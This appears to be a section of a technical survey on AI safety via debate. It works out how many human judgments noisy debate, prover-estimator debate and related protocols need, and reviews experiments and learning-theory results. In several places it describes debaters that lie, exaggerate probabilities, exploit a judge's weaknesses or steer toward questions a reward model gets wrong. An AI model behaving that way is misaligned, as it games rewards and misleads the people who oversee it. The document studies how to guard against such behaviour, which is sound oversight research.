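The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues only requires the last number to be at most 1/150, or about 0.67 percent. D = 20 is therefore enough to keep the paper's guarantee, and a dispute takes 32 × 400 × ln 100 ≈ 59,000 human queries. People don't have to be unanimous, because the errors keep shrinking as long as natural disagreement and Alice's misstatement together stay below about 8 percent per answer.

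### From three wins in five to 99 percent

The theorem guarantees the honest debater only a 3/5 chance of winning a noisy debate, so one debate does not give a reliable verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a developer can make the verdict more reliable in the usual way, by repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome.

If the honest side wins each debate with probability 0.6, it wins 60 percent of m debates on average, and the majority verdict is wrong only if the honest side's share falls at least 10 percentage points below that average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this to e^(−2m × 0.1²). Setting that limit to 1 percent gives m = ln 100/0.02 ≈ 230.3, so 231 debates are enough. Adding up the exact binomial probabilities lowers the number to 133.

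For K = 1, each dispute requires 19.9 million human queries under the published constants, so 231 debates require up to 4.6 billion. The total is lower if Bob sometimes lets a debate run to the end.

Holland and colleagues give the honest debater's chance as 2/3 when they restate the theorem. If both sides had that guarantee, 83 debates would be enough by the same inequality. But the proof they cite establishes only 3/5, so 231 debates is the safer figure.

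With the tightened constants, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 0.592 and a dishonest one with probability at most 0.443. The developer should accept her claim if she wins more than about 51.8 percent of the debates, the midpoint of these bounds. Each bound is 0.0745 from that threshold, so 416 debates are enough by Hoeffding's inequality. For K = 1, the total is 416 × 59,000 ≈ 24.5 million human queries, less than a hundredth of the published figure.

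These repetition counts apply to the hardest tasks the theorem covers, where the instructions end in "yes" only about two thirds or about one third of the time. The school-meals task is much easier. When people are nearly unanimous, the instructions almost always give the right result, and the same proof shows that an honest Alice wins about 95 percent of debates and a dishonest one at most about 7 percent. Five debates are then enough for 99 percent confidence, and with D = 20 they require up to 295,000 human queries.

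### The break-even point

Running the instructions directly needs one human query per human-judged step and is right at least two thirds of the time. Noisy debate saves human effort only if a dispute needs fewer queries than that. With the published constants, a dispute needs 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million × K² human queries, so debate saves effort only on tasks with more than about 20 million × K² human-judged steps. For a task with a billion such steps, K must be below about 7.

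This comparison slightly favours debate, because a single debate is less reliable than a single direct run. To reach 99 percent confidence, a developer needs 83 direct runs or 231 debates. At equal confidence, the break-even point rises to about 55 million × K².

With the tightened constants, the threshold falls to 59,000 × K² steps for a single run, or about 295,000 × K² at 99 percent confidence. Debate would then be worthwhile for a task with K = 1 and a million human-judged steps, which is too short to justify debate under the published constants.

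Making the school-meals task deeper does not help if its K is taken to be ρᵈ. Each further level multiplies the number of questions by nine, but it multiplies K by three and so K² by nine. By the published constants, the debate therefore needs 19.9 million times as many human judgments as direct reading at every depth. In general, a split argument can need as few judgments as direct reading on this bound only if its width q is larger than ρ². An argument with 99 items per vote and 66 in agreement meets that condition, but it needs nine levels, or about 10¹⁸ questions, before debate takes fewer judgments than direct reading under the published constants. With the tightened constants, it needs six levels, or about 940 billion questions.

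Debates need far fewer human queries if the developer sets D from how the votes actually behave. Errors shrink from level to level, so D = 20 is enough for the nine-way votes at any depth of three or more levels, and the number of queries per dispute stops growing. At six levels, the task has 9⁶ = 531,441 questions and five debates take up to 295,000 human queries, so debate takes less effort than even a single direct reading. Without Hoeffding's inequality, the five debates would take about 1.8 million queries, and the break-even point would move only one level deeper.

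### The prices side by side

All figures in the table are for the school-meals task with 729 questions. Except for prover-estimator debate, they are the amounts needed for a verdict that is right at least 99 percent of the time. The noisy rows assume near-unanimous answers and give the maximum number of human queries the repeated debates can use. In those rows, the debaters' work is given per debate and assumes a debater who estimates probabilities by sampling predicted answers.

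| Method | Human queries | AI systems' work | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading everything | 729 | None | Always right | Exact human answers |
| Alice names five of nine | 125 | 155 named items | Always right | Exact human answers |
| Written-out debate | 0 or 1 | 729 predictions each | Honest side always wins | Debaters predict every answer correctly |
| One prover, spot checks | 418 | 729 predictions | False claim passes at most 1% of the time | At least 8 wrong answers needed to reverse the result |
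| Sampling debate | 123 | Alice answers 27 sub-claims per debate | False claim passes at most 1% of the time | Every split has ρ of at most 3 |
| Sampling, filtered by Bob's predictions | 0 or 1 | As above, plus 123 predictions by Bob | As above | Bob predicts every sampled answer correctly |
| Prover-estimator debate | 1 per debate | Over 2 × 10¹⁴ × n by the published limit | Average reward of at least 1/81 for honesty, no verdict | ρ of at most 3, and Alice knows every sub-claim |
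| Noisy debate, published constants, K = 27 | 72.5 billion (5 debates) | 26 trillion predictions | Right at least 99% of the time | Fresh, independent human answers |
| Noisy debate, tightened constants, K = 27 | 301 million (7 debates) | 77 billion predictions | As above | As above |
| Noisy debate, D = 20 | 295,000 (5 debates) | 106 million predictions | As above | As above, and the tree of votes is fixed |

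The written-out debate needs one query and the sampling debate needs 123 because the search relies on Bob's predictions in the former and on people in the latter. Without such predictions, better mathematics could not reduce the 123 queries below 27.

The constants and the bound on K account for nearly all the differences among the noisy rows. The number of judgments needed for a single dispute falls from 14.5 billion to 59,000, a factor of about 246,000, while only the tolerance and the number of people asked change in the rules of the debate. Hoeffding's inequality contributes a factor of 6, and choosing D for this particular tree contributes a factor of about 41,000.

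The remaining gap between 59,000 queries and one is partly due to a loose bound and partly real, because measuring divided opinion precisely takes a large poll. A much smaller poll would be enough for a question on which everybody agrees, but the protocol sets one sample size for every question before Bob picks one to dispute.

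## From one verdict to a training run

Training a model through debate takes many debates on many questions. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only the judge's questions to people as human input during training, and they expect to need none afterwards. A debate still runs on every new task, but without human input. The developer trusts Alice's output as long as Bob does not object. The researchers conclude that training can extend to tasks of any complexity with a bounded number of human judgments.

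That bound holds for each debate. For a whole training run, the human cost is a product of three factors:

human queries = debates played × share of debates in which the judge asks people × human queries per call

The theorems fix the third factor and limit the second:

| Protocol | Share of debates in which the judge asks people | Human queries per call |
|---|---|---|
| Written-out debate, exact answers | At most 1 | 1 |
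| Noisy debate, K = 1, published constants | At most about 1 in 50 if both debaters are honest | 19.9 million |
| Prover-estimator debate | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling debate | 1, unless Alice fails an earlier check | 1 |

No theorem fixes the number of debates in a training run. A run of 10,000 prover-estimator debates takes 10,000 human answers. The same number of noisy debates takes about 4 billion answers if Bob disputes one in 50, and 199 billion if he disputes them all.

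### A reward only has to be right on average

Someone who acts on a verdict needs that verdict to be right, but a wrong reward in one training debate does little harm. Over thousands of updates, the training algorithm nudges the model towards whatever earned more reward than usual. If each reward equals the correct value plus random noise that averages zero, the nudges caused by the noise largely cancel, though mistakes that most people share do not. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* therefore defines effective supervision as supervision that creates the same incentives as unlimited human judgment would.

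Training therefore doesn't need the repetitions that make a verdict reliable. On the hardest tasks, the noisy protocol takes up to 231 debates to settle one question with 99 percent confidence. A developer training a model can use those 231 debates on 231 different questions, because each debate gives the debaters an incentive to be honest. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an honest debater with a 3/5 chance of winning averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and a dishonest one with a 2/5 chance averages −0.2.

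The developer may also be able to ask fewer people within a debate, depending on how the payoff uses their answers. In prover-estimator debate, if Alice bets that Bob's probability p is too low, her last payoff is the human answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) minus p. Suppose Bob says 60 percent, and 75 percent of people would say yes. Alice gains 0.4 from a "yes" and loses 0.6 from a "no", so she averages 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, which is the error in Bob's number (0.75 − 0.60). Asking one randomly chosen person therefore gives the right payoff on average, and asking 20 million people would only reduce the noise.

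The guarantee tolerates less noise than the payoff does, because the theorem assumes that every question has one correct human answer. Suppose 5 percent of raters get each question wrong in the school-meals task, where ρ = 3 and d = 3. Bob can then state 95 percent for a true answer without penalty. This lets him be off by 15 percentage points about a study, 45 about a region, and 100 about the programme, so he can deny a true conclusion without contradicting himself. He can do this whenever more than 1/27 of raters, or about 3.7 percent, are wrong. Taking the majority answer of three raters would reduce a 5 percent error rate to 0.7 percent. Bob could then bias his opening probability by only about 20 percentage points without penalty, but each debate would need three human answers.

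The noisy protocol's test doesn't work with one answer. With K = 1, the judge accepts Alice's stated probability if it is within 1/600 of the observed share of "yes" answers. If she truthfully states 75 percent and the judge asks one person, the observed share is either 0 or 100 percent, so she loses either way. If she falsely states 100 percent, she wins three times in four, so training on this reward would teach her to exaggerate.

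### Replacing the test with a scoring rule

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. One example is the Brier score, which charges a forecaster the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. To use it in the noisy protocol, Bob would have to state his own probability b when he aborts. One person then gives an answer y, and the comparison between Alice's probability a and Bob's is

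(y − a)² − (y − b)².

If the true share of "yes" answers is π, the average of this expression is (π − a)² − (π − b)². The randomness of individual answers adds π(1 − π) to the average of each square, so it cancels. For example, suppose π is 75 percent, Alice states 75 percent and Bob states 40 percent. The average is then 0 − 0.35² = −0.1225, which favours Alice because her error is smaller.

The developer can't simply pay out this score, because Bob could use it to escape a defeat. If the draws have gone Alice's way and she is about to earn 1, Bob can abort and repeat her own probability. The two squares are then equal and he pays nothing. To prevent this, an abort has to count as a win for Alice, minus a penalty if Bob's number is better:

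Alice's payoff after an abort = 1 − λ × [(y − a)² − (y − b)²]

The multiplier λ must be large because the protocol has to penalize small lies. If Bob knows the true share and Alice is off by 1/150, their scores differ by 1/22,500 on average. Turning her win into a loss changes her payoff by 2, so λ must be 45,000. When 75 percent of people agree, the payoff from a single answer then typically swings by about 260, whereas the payoff from an ordinary debate is at most 1. The payoff has to be averaged over about 17,000 disputes before these swings shrink to the size of the penalty.

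With the scoring rule, the number of human answers therefore still grows as D², but the developer can collect them one at a time over many debates instead of asking millions of people about every disputed question. The 17,000 disputes can also be about different questions, provided Alice makes the same kind of error in them.

The published guarantee does not cover this version. Its proof relies on an honest Alice winning at least 49 times in 50 after an abort, which is no longer true when the payoff varies this much. A new proof would have to work with average payoffs and show that Bob gains almost nothing by choosing when to abort, and that an honest Bob with slightly wrong estimates still makes lying unprofitable. The honest debaters' errors look manageable, because an estimate that is off by 1/(8D) changes the average payoff by at most 45,000/1,200², or about 0.03.

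### How many debates reveal a reward gap

With ρ = 3 and d = 3, the reward gap in prover-estimator debate is 1/81 if Bob's error η is negligible. To tell an average of 1/81 from 0, a developer has to measure the average to within half the gap, or 1/162.

If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of n payoffs is off by s or more to 2e^(−ns²/2). Setting this to 1 percent with s = 1/162 gives

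n = 2 × ln 200 × 162² ≈ 278,000 debates.

Halving the gap makes the number of debates four times as large, because n depends on 1/s². The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Case | Reward gap | Debates | Human queries, if every debate calls the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy debate, K = 1, published constants | 0.4 | 265 | 5.3 billion |
| Noisy debate, K = 1, tightened constants | 0.3 | 477 | 28 million |
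| Prover-estimator, ρ = 2, d = 3 | 1/16 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Prover-estimator, ρ = 3, d = 3 | 1/81 | 278,000 | 278,000 |
| Prover-estimator, ρ = 3, d = 5 | 1/729 | 22.5 million | 22.5 million |
| Prover-estimator, ρ = 4, d = 5 | 1/4,096 | 711 million | 711 million |

The 278,000 debates require as many human judgments as answering every question in 381 school-meals tasks. For a task this small, having people label the answers directly is probably a better use of their time. Prover-estimator debate has an advantage only when the full argument has far more than 729 questions but ρ and d stay small.

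Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that about ρᵈ debates are enough to see a training signal. For ρ = 3 and d = 3, that is some multiple of 27. This estimate is right when the signal is a rare event that never happens to an honest debater. The sampling protocol of Li and colleagues has such a signal, which is why 123 debates were enough for the school-meals task. But prover-estimator payoffs vary for honest and dishonest debaters alike, so training has to detect a small average difference despite this noise.

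How much the payoff varies depends on the debaters. For a gap of 1/81, a normal approximation gives about 174,000 × v debates, where v is the variance of the payoff. That is about 174,000 debates if the payoff's standard deviation is 1, and about 1,700 if it is 0.1. When both debaters know all the answers and state them with certainty, honest Alice earns exactly 1/81 every time, so v is 0. The formal definition puts payoffs between −1 and 1, but with ρ = 3 and d = 3 the printed rewards can add up to 1/81 + 1/27 + 1/9 + 1/3 + 1 ≈ 1.49. With that wider range, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 615,000 debates.

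Progress also becomes harder to detect as Alice improves. If she already answers 90 percent of questions correctly, correcting the rest is only guaranteed to raise her average payoff by a tenth of the gap, or 1/810. Detecting a rise that small takes a hundred times as many debates, or 27.8 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average payoff to judge whether training has succeeded, but a developer would need about 111 million debates to distinguish perfect answers from 95 percent correct ones this way.

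These figures measure how hard it is to compare two ways of playing. A training run makes many small adjustments and doesn't need 99 percent confidence in each, so it could succeed with fewer debates than a formal comparison takes. It could also need many more, because training has to find the better way of playing as well as distinguish it from the worse one. Only experiments can determine the number, and Guan and Hou's experiments did not produce a clear improvement that could be used to estimate it.

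### Why the judge matters even when nobody calls

In the noisy protocol, honest debaters with accurate estimates rarely call the judge. Bob objects only when Alice's probability differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2D), and he mistakenly objects in at most one debate in 50.

A model at the start of training will not be this accurate. With D = 150, Bob's threshold is a third of a percentage point. If each debater's predictions are typically off by one point, independently of the other's, the two predictions differ by more than the threshold on about 81 percent of human questions, and Bob aborts almost every debate within the first few questions. For a task with 500 human questions, the typical error has to fall to about 0.06 percentage points before only one debate in 50 has a dispute. With D = 20, it only has to fall to 0.43 points. A looser tolerance therefore reduces both the number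 of human judgments per call and the number of calls.

Most of the human queries then come early in the run. Suppose Bob disputes all of the first 10,000 debates and one in 50 of the next 90,000. The judge gets 11,800 calls, 85 percent of them in the first tenth of the run. At 59,000 human queries per call (D = 20), the run needs about 700 million queries.

The judge still has to be available for the rest of the run, even if objections are rare. Alice states honest probabilities because Bob can have people check them. If his objections had no consequences, she could state whatever numbers made her win. If the developer instead stopped asking people and let Bob win every dispute, he would object every time.

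A falling number of calls does not prove that the debaters are honest, because Bob may share Alice's mistakes or have learned to object too little. Developers still need to have people judge a random sample of undisputed questions.

Asking people to settle only some disputes saves human effort only if other sources of noise are larger than the noise from the human answers. If the judge asks people in one dispute out of ten and multiplies the resulting payoff by ten, the average payoff stays correct, but the payoff's variance grows about tenfold. Training then needs about ten times as many debates for the same precision, so the number of human queries hardly changes.

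A similar problem remains after training. If honest debaters disagree in one debate out of 50 and the system handles a million tasks a day, Bob objects to as many as 20,000 of them. The developer trusts Alice when Bob is silent, but that rule doesn't cover tasks where he objects. Unless the developer is willing to discard these tasks, deployment also requires human judgments. Users may also ask about topics for which nobody has compared the debaters' predictions with human opinion.

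### What the debaters have to know about people

The formula at the start of this section doesn't include the human judgments needed to teach the debaters how people judge. In the noisy protocol with K = 1, honest debaters have to predict, to within 1/(8D) = 1/1,200, the share of people who would say yes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this knowledge to come from pretraining (a model's initial training on large amounts of text) and from self-play (two models arguing with each other). But text records what some people chose to write, and it seldom shows how a random sample of people would divide over whether a particular new study has a clear flaw. In self-play, the models learn something new about people only when the judge asks people.

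Polling one question with 75 percent support to a typical error of 1/1,200 would take 0.75 × 0.25 × 1,200² = 270,000 answers. Learning patterns that hold across questions can reduce the number of answers a model needs per question. In the simplest textbook case, opinion depends on m numbers that the model has to estimate, and reaching the same typical error takes about 270,000 × m answers in total, or 27 million if m = 100. With D = 20, the permitted error is 1/160, and the total for m = 100 falls to 480,000.

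These answers are collected once, and every later debate can use the result. The 27 million answers are only slightly more than a single dispute takes under the published constants, and the 480,000 are about as many as eight disputes take under the tightened ones. But the estimate is optimistic because it concerns the typical error, while the theorem requires accuracy at every step of the debate, including on questions that a dishonest opponent chose because they are unusual.

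In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think that this kind of knowledge deserves more attention than computing power, because AI systems are likely to surpass people mainly by learning facts about the world that people have not learned. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If it appears to solve a problem that is intractable in general, it has probably learned which cases occur in nature. On this view, theorems that assume the debaters already know the answers leave out the most important part of training.

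### Reward models in place of people

In ordinary training from human feedback, developers collect a limited number of human judgments and train a reward model to predict them, then use the model to score everything else. If a reward model answered the judge's questions in a debate, the number of human judgments needed would be the number of labels used to build it, no matter how many debates followed. The debaters would also not need to know people so precisely, because they would only have to predict the reward model, which they could query as often as they liked.

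The guarantee would then be about the reward model's opinions. This changes little if they are close enough to human opinions on every question. Suppose the model's predicted share of "yes" answers is always within two percentage points of the true human share. By the definition of K, the probability of a final "yes" changes by at most 2K percentage points. For K = 1, an honest Alice still wins with probability at least (2/3 − 0.02 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.61. For K = 27, the bound allows a change of 54 points, so the guarantee no longer holds.

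The condition "on every question" is hard to meet because a reward model may be accurate on typical questions and badly wrong on a few. Training rewards a debater for finding those few. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a judge built this way is likely to be flawed.

The evidence from trained systems is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments that used language models as judges. Wells and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning by training debaters against a weaker judge model, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training with debate reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback. Li and colleagues add that large-scale training for mathematics has already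 used a similar arrangement, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether AI judges respond to debate as people do. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each of at most 100 words. The experiments with people had 507 participants. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With GPT-5.2 as judge, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

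The AI judges were more accurate than the people both before and after the debates, so the results don't show that people are better judges. The people's accuracy started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. But a reward model that replaces people in training has to react to arguments as people would, and the two AI judges reacted differently from people and from each other. The experiment tested judgments of whole debates, and a model may imitate people more reliably on the short, narrow questions that the theoretical protocols produce.

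Prover-estimator debate can combine a reward model with occasional human answers because its payoff depends linearly on the answer. The developer uses the model's answer in every debate and also asks a person in a random 2 percent of debates. If the two answers differ, the developer subtracts the model's answer from the person's, multiplies the result by 50, and adds that to the model's answer before calculating the payoff. The average payoff is then the same as if people had answered every time, no matter how wrong the model is.

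If the model disagrees with people on 2 percent of questions, this correction adds 0.02 × 49 ≈ 0.98 to the variance of the payoff. If the variance was 1 before the correction, a gap of 1/81 now takes about 345,000 debates instead of 174,000. But people answer in only 2 percent of those debates, so the number of human answers falls from 174,000 to about 6,900. If the debaters learn to steer towards questions that the model gets wrong, the disagreement rate rises and the developer needs more human answers, but the rewards remain right on average. The noisy protocol's threshold test can't use this correction, for the same reason that it can't use a single human answer.

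### What learning theory has proved

One line of research does study how many rounds debaters need to learn. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AI safety by debate via regret minimization*, treat debate as a game that the same players repeat many times. (A later version is titled *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*.) The main obstacle is the number of possible moves, since a statement of up to 100 words can take roughly 2¹⁷⁰⁰ forms, too many for any algorithm to try.

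Learning is measured by regret, the difference between what a debater earned over all rounds and what the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight. The AI is modeled as a device that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has said so far. Earlier work had shown that exact best replies are not enough for efficient learning. The device must add random noise to the rewards before it chooses, so that an opponent can't anticipate its choices. With this noise, the regret after R rounds is at most a fixed multiple of √(R ln N), where N is the number of possible statements. In a zero-sum game, if both debaters keep their regret low, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

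The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of N, so learning is possible in principle. For N = 2¹⁷⁰⁰, ln N is about 1,178. If the fixed multiple were 1, the average regret per round would fall below 1/10 after about 118,000 rounds and below 1/81 after about 7.7 million. The number of rounds again grows as one over the square of the gap.

Li and colleagues say this work aims to keep both the learning and the judge's effort computationally efficient. The theorems limit the number of rounds and the amount of computation, but not the number of human judgments. Every round needs at least one verdict to produce a payoff. The best-reply device needs many more, because it depends on how the judge would have ruled on statements that nobody made. Chen and colleagues count each use of the device as a single step. In practice, the missing verdicts would have to come from a reward model or from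 the debaters' predictions of human judgment.

Their experiments used no human judges either. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions. The judge chose the correct answer more often when the debaters received slightly randomised rewards and varied their wording. The improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045, one-sided test).

According to Lechner and colleagues, a second paper, by Buzaglo and colleagues (2025), also gives efficient learning strategies for a game with fixed payoffs. Lechner and colleagues object that in both papers' models the debaters never have to learn how the judge decides, and that both assume the equilibrium answer is correct. In Lechner and colleagues' own model, the debaters know only that the judge belongs to some class of possible judges. In each round they receive a question, Alice proposes an answer, the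 two exchange arguments, and the judge announces a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer. The measure of success is the number of rounds in which Alice's proposal is wrong.

Lechner and colleagues construct cases in this model where debaters who try to beat each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a constant number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments whose verdicts reveal most about the judge, whereas competing debaters choose arguments in order to win. For cooperating debaters that make no random choices, the paper defines the debate learning dimension, which gives the smallest achievable number of mistakes. The judge still has to give a verdict in every round, including those in which Alice is right, so a limit on mistakes doesn't limit the number of human judgments.

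Misjudged rounds do more damage here than in ordinary learning from labels. For every constant m above 1, Lechner and colleagues find cases in which the best learner makes only m mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of m × k mistakes if the judge is wrong in k rounds. For example, if m is 10 and people misjudge 100 of 10,000 debates, the trained debater can give on the order of 1,000 wrong answers. Its error rate is then around 10 percent, although the judge's is 1 percent, and more debates judged at the same error rate do not bring it down to 1 percent. A comparable learner that sees the answers directly, with 100 of them wrong, makes about 100 mistakes plus a smaller term that grows with the square root of 100 × 10.
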